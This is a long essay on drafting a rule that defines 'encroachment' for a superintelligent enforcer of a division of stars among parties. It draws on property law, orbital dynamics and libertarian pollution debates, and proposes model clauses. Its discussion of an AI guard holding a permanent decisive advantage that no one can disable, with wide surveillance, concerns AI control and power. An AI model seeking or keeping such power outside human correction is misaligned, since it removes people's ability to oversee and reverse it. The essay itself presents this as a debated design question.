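# Defining encroachment for an enforcer of divided cosmic resources

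## What the enforcer guards and why the rule must come first

In several proposals for the far future, people, groups or whole civilisations with different values divide the stars among themselves, and each does as it likes with its share. Something has to enforce the division. Because the shares lie light-years apart and may last for billions of years, the usual candidate is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine far more capable than any human, whose only job is to stop one owner from encroaching on another. The ASI needs a definition of encroachment that it can apply without judging whose values are better, since the owners disagree about that. Nobody appears to have published a full definition, though property law, physics and the formal study of harm provide material for one.

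Suppose two neighbours, party A and party B, hold stars 4.2 light-years apart, about the distance from the Sun to Proxima Centauri. A wants to take its planets apart and build computers from them. B wants wild planets and considers A's project a desecration. The agreement that gives each of them a star is the division. A party may be a person, a group or a civilisation, and its holding is the matter, energy and space the division assigns to it. Light, heat, dust, radio signals and spacecraft can all travel from A's holding to B's, and any such effect is a spillover. Encroachment is the narrower category of acts, or failures to contain something, by which one party violates another's holding. The enforcer is an AI whose only mandate is to uphold the division. A's star already shines faintly on B's planets, so an enforcer that treated every spillover as encroachment would have to act immediately.

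### A guard in every system

The fullest statement of the problem is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends against outsiders. The paper proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an ASI nightwatchman. In the colony the probe founds, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one there could defeat or disable it. To keep it, the nightwatchman would have to monitor the growth of heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and make sure that each new superintelligence either shares its purpose or cannot interfere. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and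 broke no rule against wasteful racing for territory. It would also audit how colonists use computing power and other resources, to catch forbidden projects. Enforcing contracts between distant systems is an optional addition, and collecting taxes for public goods is a tentative one.

The idea had been circulating for a while when a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mentioned it in passing. Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that a nightwatchman could keep a colony from "sending out probes to seize space resources that belong to others". Most of the difficulty in drafting the rule is in defining "seize" and "belong".

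The reason to put a guard in each system, rather than a court at the centre, is that messages travel no faster than light. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with messages taking up to about three months, the length of a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. A message from A to B takes about seventeen times as long.

The delay matters even more for an attack. Suppose A launches a fleet at B's star at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring acceleration time, the light of the launch reaches B after 4.2 years and the fleet after 4.67, so B has roughly 170 days of warning. At 99% of light speed, B has about two weeks. An enforcer in A's system sees the fleet while A is still building it.

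Punishment afterwards has other weaknesses. The wrongdoer keeps what it gained before being punished. In one of Forethought's examples, Earl on Earth honours a bargain with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before learning that Andy has cheated all along. Somebody also has to volunteer to punish the wrongdoer, and those in galaxies close to an aggressor would mostly prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. Some acts would leave nobody to carry out the punishment.

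An older argument is that distance rules out any government between the stars. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) describes the philosopher Émile P. Torres's version, in which colonies would diverge into different species, lose touch with one another and acquire weapons so powerful that deterrence fails, and no common power (Hobbes's "Leviathan") could form to keep the peace. This is a good argument against rule from a distant capital, but it has less force against identical guards that set out with the colonists and never need orders from home.

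### What defence dominance leaves open

Perhaps the parties could defend themselves. Space is "defence dominant" if destroying a defender takes far more matter and energy than the defender needs to survive. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) makes the most detailed case that it is, imagining a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away.

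The attacker has three kinds of weapon. Lasers powered by whole stars arrive without warning and destroy almost anything they hit, but their operators aim with information that is five million years out of date by the time the beam lands, so a defender who keeps its habitats moving at random is very hard to hit. Projectiles near the speed of light can steer as they approach, but the flash of their launch arrives first, and the defender needs only to blind them and nudge them off course, which takes far fewer resources than launching them did. Invasion ships must carry fuel for braking, and braking makes them visible for thousands of years. Conquest would therefore use more resources than it could gain. Millidge, who disclaims any training as a physicist, allows exceptions for attackers driven by ideology, young or unprepared defenders, and installations tied to fixed points such as stars.

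Wiblin, in *War in space*, a popular account of the same argument, expects a "stable patchwork" in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. He also notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it should be smaller between A and B. A sees B's system as it was 4.2 years ago, and a beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive, so A aims with information 8.4 years out of date, compared with five million years between galaxies. Far fewer things will have moved in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do extend defence dominance to single star systems, on the grounds that distance removes most reasons to attack and that a cloud of dust would wreck anything arriving near light speed. But they give these grounds only in a footnote, where they also admit that they know of no standard discussion of the question. Defence dominance between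 neighbouring stars is therefore a reasonable guess with little support.

Deterrence and isolation are further reasons to expect peace. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that a threat of retaliation can deter a first strike across interstellar distances, because a weapon that can hit back is much easier to build than one that can completely disarm an opponent. Danaher argues that isolated colonies have little to fight about because they share no resources and seldom talk, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

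Even if all of this is true, a strong defence would still not prevent many harms. Defence dominance concerns attacks, which a defender can see coming and has reason to deflect. Forethought lists three harms that one rogue system could do without conquering anyone. It could burn up resources in a race to claim more of them. It could set off a catastrophe that spreads through the galaxy, such as vacuum decay, which physicists have not ruled out. Or it could create suffering on a vast scale at home, where a strong defence would protect it from anyone who wanted to intervene. More ordinary spillovers are also a problem. B cannot deter heat that A never aimed at anyone, and threatening to retaliate would require B to announce how much heat is too much, so deterrence also needs a definition of encroachment.

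### An unbeatable guard needs an exact remit

Forethought acknowledges most of the nightwatchman's drawbacks. The guard would need extensive surveillance to detect superweapons, departing spacecraft and plots against itself, which might mean monitoring every large industrial facility in every system. Some conceptions of freedom, self-determination and privacy rule out such monitoring, and for people who hold them the future would be worth less. Forethought proposes aiming enforcement narrowly at harms on a galactic scale, watching closely only where a lapse would be catastrophic, and perhaps having the guards switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has put the galaxies out of one another's reach. It would not trust any present government with such powers. It also calls it a crux that there be strong guarantees the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, and without them it "would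 probably oppose" the whole scheme.

Forethought expects "provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits" to become possible. Provable security and a precise remit are separate achievements. A formal proof might show that a machine follows its code, but it could not show that the code's definition of "encroachment" picks out the right acts, and if the word has no exact meaning there is nothing to prove.

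Forethought has a similar worry that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral and social progress, while a minimal one invites rogue actors to exploit loopholes. In the case of A and B, a rule against any effect on a neighbour would forbid A to run a furnace, but a rule only against landing on a neighbour's planets would let A burn them with a beam.

The rule must be worded before the probes leave, because an enforcer that leaves late may never catch up. Forethought points out that slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose no threat, but that an enforcer must be in place before any probe that could win a race for territory departs, since a rogue colony might outrun or overpower whatever follows it. The race could start abruptly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed, one for each galaxy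 within reach, would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. If defenders then hold what they settle, the first allocation becomes permanent.

Loose wording is more dangerous at larger scales. Under the proposal, the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all of the future, should be far below one. With about 100 billion stars in each of those ten billion galaxies, a guard at every star would mean 10²¹ guards, so each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be far below 10⁻²¹. Varying the machines' designs protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a badly drafted clause, because every design would enforce the same text. A commenter on a forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* sensibly suggested enlarging people's holdings about tenfold at a time, starting inside the solar system, to learn how the rules fail before the distances become large.

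### The liberal alternative

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, prefer institutions that people already know how to run. They argue that markets under democratic government remain the best way to steer even a future of superintelligent machines and settled galaxies. The inhabitants of large parts of the reachable universe might agree on basic constitutional rules, with wider layers of federation placing fewer demands on their members. Goldstein and Salib see externalities, the costs that fall on outsiders, as failed bargains. If bargaining were cheap enough, polluters and their neighbours would settle on an efficient level of pollution, and AI should make bargaining cheaper. They add that externalities are nearly always local, like the risk of a car crash.

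They are sceptical of an all-powerful guard. No institution in history has been as dominant as some forecasts of permanent AI-backed rule require, and they see no obvious reason why free societies would create one. They accept that AI-backed agreements could be very strong and long-lasting, but ask why bargainers would want that. They think much of democracy's value comes from error correction, the power to throw out bad rulers and reverse bad policies, and a fixed code under an unbeatable guard gives up a good part of that value. The nightwatchman's defenders have most trouble with this objection, because the features that make the guard reliable also make its mistakes last.

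The argument is much weaker as a case against writing a definition. A and B cannot agree on a price for A's heat until they know whether A has a right to emit it or B has a right to be free of it. Ronald Coase's economic theorem, which Goldstein and Salib rely on, predicts an efficient bargain whichever party holds the right, but only if the right has been assigned. AI also will not shorten the 8.4 years that an offer and its answer take to cross between the two stars, although each party could station a delegate in the other's system. The real disagreement with Forethought is over whether any harms reach everyone. If anyone can trigger vacuum decay, it would be such a harm, unlike a car crash.

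### What the division settles, and what it leaves alone

Most arguments about dividing the cosmos concern who should get how much. *AI 2040* imagines a broad distribution in which people receive claims on space resources and may sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique from July 2026, objects that free sale would turn one decade's wealth into permanent ownership of galaxies. It argues that this inequality would matter more for lifespans than for luxuries, since someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critique proposes either shares that nobody can sell or allocation in stages, with everything within 1,000 light-years assigned now and each further shell assigned later through a contest or civic process.

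An enforcer can ignore nearly all of this. If A's machines mine B's planet, A encroaches, whether B got the planet by purchase, by lottery or as a reward for good behaviour. But the terms of the division matter to the enforcer in two cases. If shares can't be sold, B's consent is not enough to make a transfer valid, so the division has to state which kinds of consent count. And if A takes a star in a shell that nobody owns yet, the enforcer has no victim to protect unless the division names an interim holder.

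A different kind of enforcer would cap what any party may own. This is one possible response to a list of galaxy-wide catastrophes such as Jordan Stone's, which Forethought draws on. The enforcer would draw borders and hold every party below the smallest amount of resources that could set off a catastrophe, whether that is one star or a million. Only the enforcer could lawfully command more, so it could crush anyone who exceeded the cap. It would need to watch for parties that pool their resources, including those that merely want to merge for cultural reasons, and its oversight of communications is hard to reconcile with the freedom it is supposed to protect. It would also police how much a party holds, whereas the nightwatchman polices only conduct. If A buys a third star from a willing seller, A has encroached on nobody but may have broken the cap. A division of resources can include a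 cap, but exceeding it is a separate offence from encroachment.

What happens inside a holding is the other matter to keep separate from encroachment, though doing so has a moral drawback. The code Forethought envisions would protect property and forbid both the destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering. *AI 2040* includes a list of Universal Rights. If A fills its computers with minds in torment, nothing crosses into B's holding. To forbid this, an enforcer would have to decide which computations suffer and how much suffering is too much, and parties with different values may never agree on either question. The parties could still adopt such a prohibition, and many people would think a division without one indefensible. But they would need to define it separately, because an enforcer that only guards boundaries would not stop the torment.

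All of this assumes that anyone will respect ownership after superintelligence arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* calls that assumption a failure of imagination. If so, there will be no division to uphold and the drafting is wasted effort. If holdings do survive, a first clause follows from the separations above, though no published proposal contains it in these words:

> **Clause 1 (mandate).** The enforcer shall act only to prevent, stop or repair encroachment. What a party does within its own holding is outside the mandate unless that conduct, or a failure to contain its effects, violates another party's holding. In applying this clause, the enforcer shall not consider what any party values or whether it deserves its holding.

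## Saying what each party holds when stars move

Clause 1 forbids one party from violating another's holding, so the enforcer must be able to tell what belongs to A and what belongs to B at any time in the next several billion years. A division could describe a holding as a region of space, a list of bodies, or a quantity of matter or energy. No published work appears to compare the three. Forethought does not specify how the parties should record their holdings. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to a trade in whole galaxies, and such a trade suggests that each holding would be a list of bodies.

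### Fixed regions

Defining holdings by region has the advantage of leaving nothing out. If A and B draw a border halfway between their stars, everything on B's side belongs to B, including bodies that nobody has discovered. Spain and Portugal used this approach in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from the Caribbean, when they had no maps and no agreement on whether he had found a new continent. They split the non-Christian world along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Spain taking the west and Portugal the east. The line assigned land that neither had seen, including the part of Brazil that fell to Portugal, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. But navigators could not yet measure longitude well, and the treaty did not fix where the line ran on the far side of the globe. As a result, the two crowns quarreled over the Moluccas,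 the spice islands of modern Indonesia, and did not settle the dispute until 1529.

Stars move, so a rule that assigns each party a fixed region of space can change who owns them. Suppose A's and B's stars are 4.2 light-years apart, and B's is heading straight for A's at a relative speed of 20 km/s. It covers one light-year in about 15,000 years, so it crosses the halfway border after about 31,000. Though no one has done anything, the star and its wild planets then belong to A under the fixed-region rule.

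That speed is fairly slow. In *Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood and the special case of GJ 710*, Fernandez-Puig, Morales and colleagues (2026) calculated the close passes of 3,765 star systems within 25 parsecs (about 80 light-years) of the Sun. The median relative speed was about 61 km/s. A star moving at that speed covers 4.2 light-years in less than 21,000 years.

The border also needs a reference frame. The Sun orbits the centre of the Galaxy at about 230 km/s, so within a few thousand years both stars would move away from a border fixed relative to that centre. The parties would do better to have the border move at the average velocity of nearby stars, though individual stars would still drift across it.

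### The case of Gliese 710

Gliese 710 is a star with about 60% of the Sun's mass, now 62 light-years away and coming almost directly towards the Solar System. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues predict that it will pass within 0.2 light-years of the Sun in 1.34 million years. If the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the Sun, extends 1.6 light-years out, the star will take about 70,000 years to cross it. If the Sun's owner held everything inside that shell, it would acquire Gliese 710 and any planets it has when they entered, and lose them when they left. This would happen even if the region moved with the Sun.

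The drafters also cannot write the star's future course into the agreement. Data from the older Hipparcos satellite put the pass at 0.87 light-years. Using the third data release from its successor, Gaia, *Stars that approach within one parsec of the Sun* (Bailer-Jones, 2022) puts it at 0.21 light-years, and *Search for Close Stellar Encounters with the Solar System* (Bobylev and Bajkova, 2022) puts it at 0.17. The 0.17 figure and the 2026 one, which also uses the third release, differ by about 2,100 AU, though each study states an error below 500 AU. The fourth release should help. It came out on 2 December 2026 and covers the positions and motions of nearly two billion stars (Panyos, 2026, *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*).

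A pass as close as Gliese 710's happens to a given star about once in 48 million years, and a pass within one parsec (3.26 light-years) about once in 95,000 years. In a billion years, each star would have about 20 of the closer passes and more than 10,000 of the wider ones, so a division meant to last that long has to allow for both.

### How the Galaxy scrambles neighbours

Over longer periods the Galaxy's rotation breaks up neighbourhoods altogether. The Sun takes roughly 250 million years to orbit once. Stars at somewhat different distances from the centre travel at about the same speed, so a star on a smaller circle completes its orbit first. If A orbits 4.2 light-years closer to the centre than B, its circle is 26 light-years shorter (2π × 4.2), and A gains that much on B every orbit.

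Differences in speed matter far more. If everything orbits at about 230 km/s, a star moving 20 km/s faster than its neighbours in the direction of rotation moves outward onto an orbit with an average radius about 2,300 light-years larger. It then falls behind them by about 14,000 light-years per orbit.

The Sun's siblings, the stars born with it in one cluster, are an example of how stars that form together can drift apart. *The lost siblings of the Sun* (2009) estimated that about 2% of them are still within 100 parsecs of the Sun. A reply, *Is it possible to reveal the lost siblings of the Sun?* (2010), was more pessimistic. In most of its simulations, no more than several of about a thousand siblings ended up near the Sun, although in a few, several tens did. It compared the spreading to diffusion. In some of the models in *The evolution of the Sun's birth cluster* (2016), siblings end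 up nearly 10,000 light-years closer to or farther from the Galaxy's centre than the Sun.

A and B will therefore not stay neighbours, and each will acquire thousands of new ones. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that most models of galactic settlement have ignored this by treating the stars as stationary. They calculate that drifting stars could carry settlements across the Galaxy within about 300 million years, however slow the settlers' own ships. A border treaty between two parties would be obsolete long before then, so the same rule has to work for any pair.

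### Quantities

If B's share is defined as a quantity, such as 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of matter (about the mass of the Sun), it stays the same wherever the matter moves. Quantities are also easy to divide equally.

A total does not specify which matter a party holds, so A could dismantle B's wild planets and send back the same mass of hydrogen without changing B's total. The enforcer could not object that a forest is worth more than hydrogen, because Clause 1 forbids it to consider what B values. Even theft would be hard to detect, since removing a planet the size of the Earth changes the total by 0.0003%. Totals also shrink without theft. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of matter into light every second, and a share of "everything reachable" would shrink as cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach.

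These objections have little force where one kilogram really is as good as another, as with interstellar gas.

### Lists of bodies

A list of each party's stars still applies when the stars move, and existing law treats launched objects in roughly the same way. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, ownership of a launched object, including anything built on another world, does not depend on where the object is, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction (Haqq-Misra 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). But the treaty also bars states from claiming territory in space. It would not let a state hold A's star itself, so a division of stars among states would have to replace or override it. Haqq-Misra doubts that any new space treaty would attract enough of the major spacefaring states, though he offers this as a working hypothesis drawn from history.

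He also argues that distance limits what any authority on Earth could do. The treaty requires states to supervise their private missions continuously and to open installations to visiting inspectors, and neither is practical between stars. Signal delays would force distant missions to make some decisions for themselves.

A central register of holdings would have the same delays. B would learn of a change in A's entry 4.2 years late, and a party across the Galaxy might learn of it 100,000 years late. So an enforcer should be able to use the original list and its own local measurements to work out who holds a body.

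However, the list can't name everything, because two billion stars are only about 2% of the Galaxy's total. One solution is to assign each uncatalogued star and planet once, by the region it occupies on an agreed date, and let it stay with that party wherever it moves. The date needs a stated frame of reference, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. For A and B, which are 4.2 light-years apart and have a relative speed of 20 km/s, the disagreement is about two and a half hours. Across the Galaxy, at the same speed, it is nearly seven years, long enough to matter for a body close to a border.

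For comets and other small bodies, physics supplies a test that is independent of anyone's values. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues needed to separate true binary stars from stars that merely travel together, so they compared each pair's energy of motion with its gravitational energy:

R = r v² / 2G(m₁ + m₂)

Here r is the distance between the bodies, v their relative speed, m₁ and m₂ their masses and G the gravitational constant. If R is 1 or less, gravity binds the pair. The test also works for a comet and a star. At 50,000 AU from the Sun, a comet moving faster than about 190 metres per second relative to the Sun will escape. Any comets that Gliese 710 brings with it will pass at about 14 kilometres per second, which will clearly distinguish them from the Sun's.

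The same test gives a reason not to split a binary star between two parties, who would then live on top of each other permanently. (Proxima Centauri, for example, belongs to a triple system.)

### What a list leaves out

When two stars pass close to each other, some comets move from one star to the other and others are thrown into interstellar space. *Galactic Tide and Local Stellar Perturbations on the Oort Cloud* (2019) simulated the effect of passing stars, including Gliese 710, on the Sun's comets. One encounter seldom changes much, but the cumulative effect is strong. The star HD 7977 passed the Sun nearly three million years ago, and its passage may still be sending comets towards the Sun, according to Dickinson (2026) in *An Ancient Stellar Passage Altered the Orbits of Comets We See Today*.

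If B's star captures one of A's comets, both parties have a plausible claim to it. Giving it to B is the better rule because the enforcers need only measure the comet's present orbit, whereas letting A keep it would require them to remember the origin of perhaps a trillion comets. Similarly, in property law, when a river that forms a border shifts gradually, the border usually shifts with it. The rule should exclude any comet that a party has steered. The enforcers should also wait until the two stars have separated before applying it, since a comet's status could flip back and forth during the pass.

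This would be much too harsh for planets. A passing star can destabilise a planetary system, and if one of B's wild planets were thrown out, B would lose it because no star would bind it. Planets are few enough to list, so B can keep title to each one wherever it drifts.

Gas is the opposite case, because nobody can say whose it was once it has mixed with the gas between the stars. The Sun blows off more than a million tonnes a second as stellar wind. At one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, which is typical of the Galaxy's disc, there is about a third of a solar mass of interstellar gas for every star. Letting whoever collects it first keep it would invite a wasteful race, so it makes more sense for the parties to hold it jointly, each with a quota. If A takes more than its quota, the other parties are the victims. Whether a party also holds the starlight that reaches it is a harder question,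 because light is useful only where it lands.

### Zones and passage

If the agreement only listed what each party holds, A could park machines a few kilometres above B's planets without touching anything B holds. Each star therefore needs a zone of space around it that moves with the star.

The zone's size is a matter of choice, but a radius of one light-year is reasonable. If a craft enters at 90% of light speed, light from its entry reaches the star 41 days before the craft does. At the density of 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, the zones would fill only about 1% of space. Going around one adds about 2% to a ten-light-year journey. If regions instead filled all of space, a traveller would need permission from every party along the way.

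The Outer Space Treaty's guarantee of "free access" can therefore still apply between the zones, but entering one should require consent. The law of the sea lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they keep moving and do nothing harmful. The same rule would be unsafe inside the zones, because a one-kilogram craft at 90% of light speed carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb, and a small turn is enough to make a passing craft an attacking one.

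Drifting stars complicate this, because zones will overlap. Two of them do so whenever their stars come within two light-years of each other. The rate of passes rises with the square of the distance, so the 2026 encounter figures imply one overlap per star about every 250,000 years. Zones around the Sun and Gliese 710 would overlap for some 86,000 years. Splitting the overlap at the midpoint leaves each star at least 6,400 AU of its own space throughout, about 200 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. People and machines already in the area need a right to stay with their own star's bodies and to leave safely. The resulting clause, which comes from no published source, uses a list for bodies, a moving region for the space around them and a quantity for the gas:

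> **Clause 2 (holdings).**
>
> (a) The division shall list each party's stars and planets as of a stated date in a stated frame of reference, and shall assign every uncatalogued star and planet by the region it occupied on that date. These bodies stay with their holders wherever they drift.
>
> (b) Any other body belongs to the holder of the star that binds it by gravity. A body that passes from one star to another changes holder only if no party caused the change, and only once the two stars' protective zones have separated.
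>
> (c) A protective zone one light-year in radius moves with each star. A planet that has left its star keeps a smaller zone, whose size the division shall set. Where zones overlap, each point falls in the zone of the nearer body. A zone gives its holder the space inside it and the loose matter there (gas, dust and unassigned bodies that no star binds), but no body that belongs to another party.
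>
> (d) The parties hold all loose matter outside the zones in common, and each may take the quota the division allots it.
>
> (e) Any party may travel outside the zones. Entering a zone requires its holder's consent, unless natural drift has brought the zone over another party's bodies or craft. These may remain with their own star or leave by a safe route, but may not collect matter from the zone.

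## Choosing the test: crossing, damage or lost value

Clause 2 settles what belongs to B, but the enforcer also needs to know which acts by A allow it to intervene. There are three obvious options. Under a crossing test, anything physical that enters B's holding without B's consent is a violation. Under a damage test, an entry is a violation only if it impairs the holding's physical condition or use. Under a value test, any act that lowers what the holding is worth to B is a violation, even if nothing enters it.

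| What A does | Crossing test | Damage test | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights a lamp at home | Violation | No violation | Violation if B minds |
| Parks an inert machine on B's moon | Violation | No violation | Violation if B minds |
| Burns B's forests with a beam | Violation | Violation | Violation if B values the forests |
| Takes apart its own planets | No violation, if nothing reaches B | No violation, if nothing reaches B | Violation, since B thinks it a desecration |

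### A photon as a trespasser

The crossing test fails on the first row, although it looks like the simplest of the three. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1989) asks what happens if he fires a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door. Everyone agrees that this violates the neighbour's rights. He then turns the beam down to the brightness of a flashlight. If the neighbour has an absolute right to control what enters, the intensity makes no difference, and anyone who strikes a match within sight of another person's land needs that person's permission. Breathing out would also require permission, since carbon dioxide is a pollutant.

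A cannot avoid this by being far away. A lamp emitting 100 watts of light in all directions sends about two photons a second onto an Earth-sized planet 4.2 light-years away. The protective zone in Clause 2 makes the problem worse, because a sphere one light-year in radius at that distance catches about 1.4% of everything A radiates. A could not comply even by living in the dark, because warm objects radiate too.

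Distance does change the strength of what arrives. If A sent Friedman's thousand-megawatt beam through a mirror a kilometre wide, the beam would be nearly 100,000 kilometres across by the time it reached B. It would look about six times as bright as the Sun would from there, but it would harm nothing. So a sensible rule has to be based on the effects at the destination.

Friedman objects that if only significant violations count, someone must decide which ones are significant. If the owner decides, every photon may count, and if someone else decides, the rule depends on consequences, which an absolute right was supposed to avoid. He wants rules that keep out elephants but not satellites three thousand miles overhead, and he doesn't think a principle of ownership can draw the line between them.

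Philosophers had already noticed the difficulty. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural property rights of the kind John Locke defended restrict pollution so severely that they reduce the freedom they are meant to protect, yet may be too lax about risks that never turn into damage. Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, finds that none of the solutions attempted by Robert Nozick, Murray Rothbard and Eric Mack entirely succeeds. In *Libertarianism and pollution*, a short version for the IEA, a British think tank, he says more bluntly that a consistent believer in absolute rights can only hold his breath and wait to die.

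Zwolinski does find that the three share a goal, "live and let live". The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) traces the phrase to Baron Bramwell's opinion in an English case of 1862, *Bamford v. Turnley*. Neighbours tolerate some interference from each other because each also causes some. This explains well why B should tolerate A's starlight, since B's star also shines on A. It helps less when A runs furnaces and B keeps gardens, because B then imposes little on A.

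### Rothbard's two kinds of entry

*Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Rothbard 1982) is the most detailed attempt to rescue the crossing test. Rothbard, an economist and a founder of modern libertarianism, holds that the law should forbid only physical invasions of a person or of justly owned property. He thinks "harm" is far too vague to replace invasion as the test. If Bob persuades Susan to marry him just before Jim would have, Bob has harmed Jim badly. If a rival brings out a better razor blade, the old manufacturer's business loses value. Neither Bob nor the rival has invaded anyone's person or property. Rothbard concludes that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, because its value depends on what other people choose to pay. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist in the same school, later defended this position by arguing that people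 can control whether their acts physically change someone's property, but not what others think it is worth.

An enforcer has to drop the value test in any case, because the test requires finding out how much B minds what A does to its own planets, and Clause 1 forbids that. The test would also let B gain control over more and more of A's star by minding more.

Rothbard still has to deal with Friedman's photons, and he does so using the old legal distinction between trespass and nuisance. Trespass is a direct physical entry, such as felling a tree across a neighbour's boundary. Nuisance is an interference with the neighbour's use of the land, such as keeping him awake with the noise of a rolling mill. Trespass is illegal in itself, but a nuisance is illegal only if it does damage. Rothbard justifies the difference by arguing that a tangible object takes up room. While A's car stands on B's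 lawn, B cannot use that part of the lawn, whereas radio waves pass through everyone's property without stopping anyone from using it.

He therefore narrows "invasion" to crossings that interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment, and sorts entries as follows:

- Tangible or visible entries, including smoke and noxious smells, are violations in themselves.
- Entries that nobody can sense, such as radio waves, low-level radiation and invisible gases, are violations only if someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that they do harm, and that this emitter harmed this victim.
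- Noise is a violation only when it is excessive, "however vague the concept".

He makes an exception for polluters who were there before their neighbours.

Rothbard also rejects the old maxim that a landowner owns everything above the land up to the heavens, which would outlaw aviation. He prefers to limit ownership to the airspace that an owner needs in order to use the land. By that standard, the zone in Clause 2 is very large, and it is tolerable only if the rule does not count every photon inside it as a trespass.

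### Senses that can count photons

Rothbard sorts invasions by whether the owner can sense them, which gives odd results even for humans. B can see A's star but cannot see X-rays, so the starlight seems the more serious invasion, while the X-rays require proof of harm. He could treat light as he treats noise and forbid only the excess, but the test would then depend on what counts as excessive.

Rothbard's distinction between what an owner can and cannot sense fails for machines. He knew that instruments could detect gases and radio waves, but replied that only the owner's own senses matter, and a machine's instruments are its senses. Laboratories already routinely use detectors that register single photons, and a party that used a planet-sized array of them as eyes could sense A's lamp. "Insensible" would then mean only "too faint for this party's current equipment", so B could gain rights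 by buying a better telescope and lose some by switching itself off for a million years.

The philosopher J. C. Lester raises a related problem in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*. If only the senses count, undetected trespass and undetected damage are both acceptable. He also thinks Rothbard has misdescribed his own solution. Radio waves do physically invade other people's property, so Rothbard has allowed some invasions rather than refined the idea of invasion. Walter Block, who defends Rothbard, appeals to the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles. Lester would instead choose whichever outcome imposes less. He would allow a neighbour's lamp, because its photons impose on you very slightly and a ban would impose a great deal on the neighbour.

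That works well between people who care about roughly the same things, but B might dread foreign photons. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* considers such an owner, who demands an enormous payment for every ray of light or refuses payment altogether. It reports the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen's answer that people do no wrong by polluting if they have no other reasonable way to survive or lead a normal life. But what is "normal" depends largely on social convention, as the article points out. A and B may share no conventions, and a normal life for A might use the whole output of a star.

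Rothbard's point about room still holds. Two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, while two beams of starlight can pass through each other undisturbed. The enforcer can check whether one thing keeps another out of a place without asking what anyone perceives.

### Four ways out

If the crossing test is too strict, the drafters need a principled way to relax it. David Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, gives the best map of the options. He is writing about people's ownership of their own bodies, but he thinks that the problem affects any view on which property rights are uniformly strong. Such views tend to combine two commitments: that no infringement is too small to count, and that every infringement needs an equally weighty justification. Together they would forbid people to light fires or fly planes. Sobel considers four repairs:

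- **A lower limit.** A crossing counts only if its harm exceeds some amount.
- **Weights.** Every harmful crossing counts, but a smaller one needs less social benefit to justify it.
- **Kinds.** Owners have a claim only against certain kinds of crossing, such as intended ones.
- **Cross and compensate.** Anyone may cross a boundary who leaves the owner at least as well off, by the owner's own lights, as before the crossing.

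Sobel favours giving infringements different weights, which explains why you may borrow someone's tennis racket without permission to save a life but may not take their kidney. He suggests, as an illustration, that an infringement doing N units of harm might need at least 20N units of social good to justify it. Mulkeen objects that this would allow grave harm to a few people whenever the gain was large enough.

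He objects to a lower limit because a tiny increase in harm would turn a blameless act into a full violation, and many acts that each fall below the limit could add up to a serious harm. Below the limit, a pointless act would also be as permissible as a useful one, and stealing a pin would violate nobody's rights. He rejects a rule that forbids only intended crossings because it would let someone clear land with explosives while foreseeing that the blast would kill the neighbours. A rule that allows crossings with compensation, which he attributes to Nozick, still makes trivial pollution a full infringement if the polluter fails to pay.

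Sobel may be right about morality, but weights are the worst of the four options for an enforcer. The enforcer would have to compare B's loss with the good that A's project does, and the parties disagree about what is good. Sobel also shows that the loss is hard to measure. An objective measure overrides the owner's own view of what matters, a subjective one gives less protection to owners who mind less, and Clause 1 rules out both.

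Combining limits with kinds works better. The rule should separate objects from radiation and other diffuse effects. If objects have no lower limit, stealing even a pin is a violation. If the limit on diffuse effects applies to the total that reaches B, A cannot evade it by splitting one large emission into many small ones. The rule still has real drawbacks, because it jumps suddenly at the limit and leaves A free to waste light below it, but every party would at least know in advance where the limit lies.

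### Forbidding an entry or pricing it

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, would object to how the question has been put so far, because the harm runs in both directions. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, but protecting the doctor harms the confectioner. The task is to avoid the more serious harm. Similarly, if the enforcer stops A's furnaces, A loses computers, and if it doesn't, B may lose forests.

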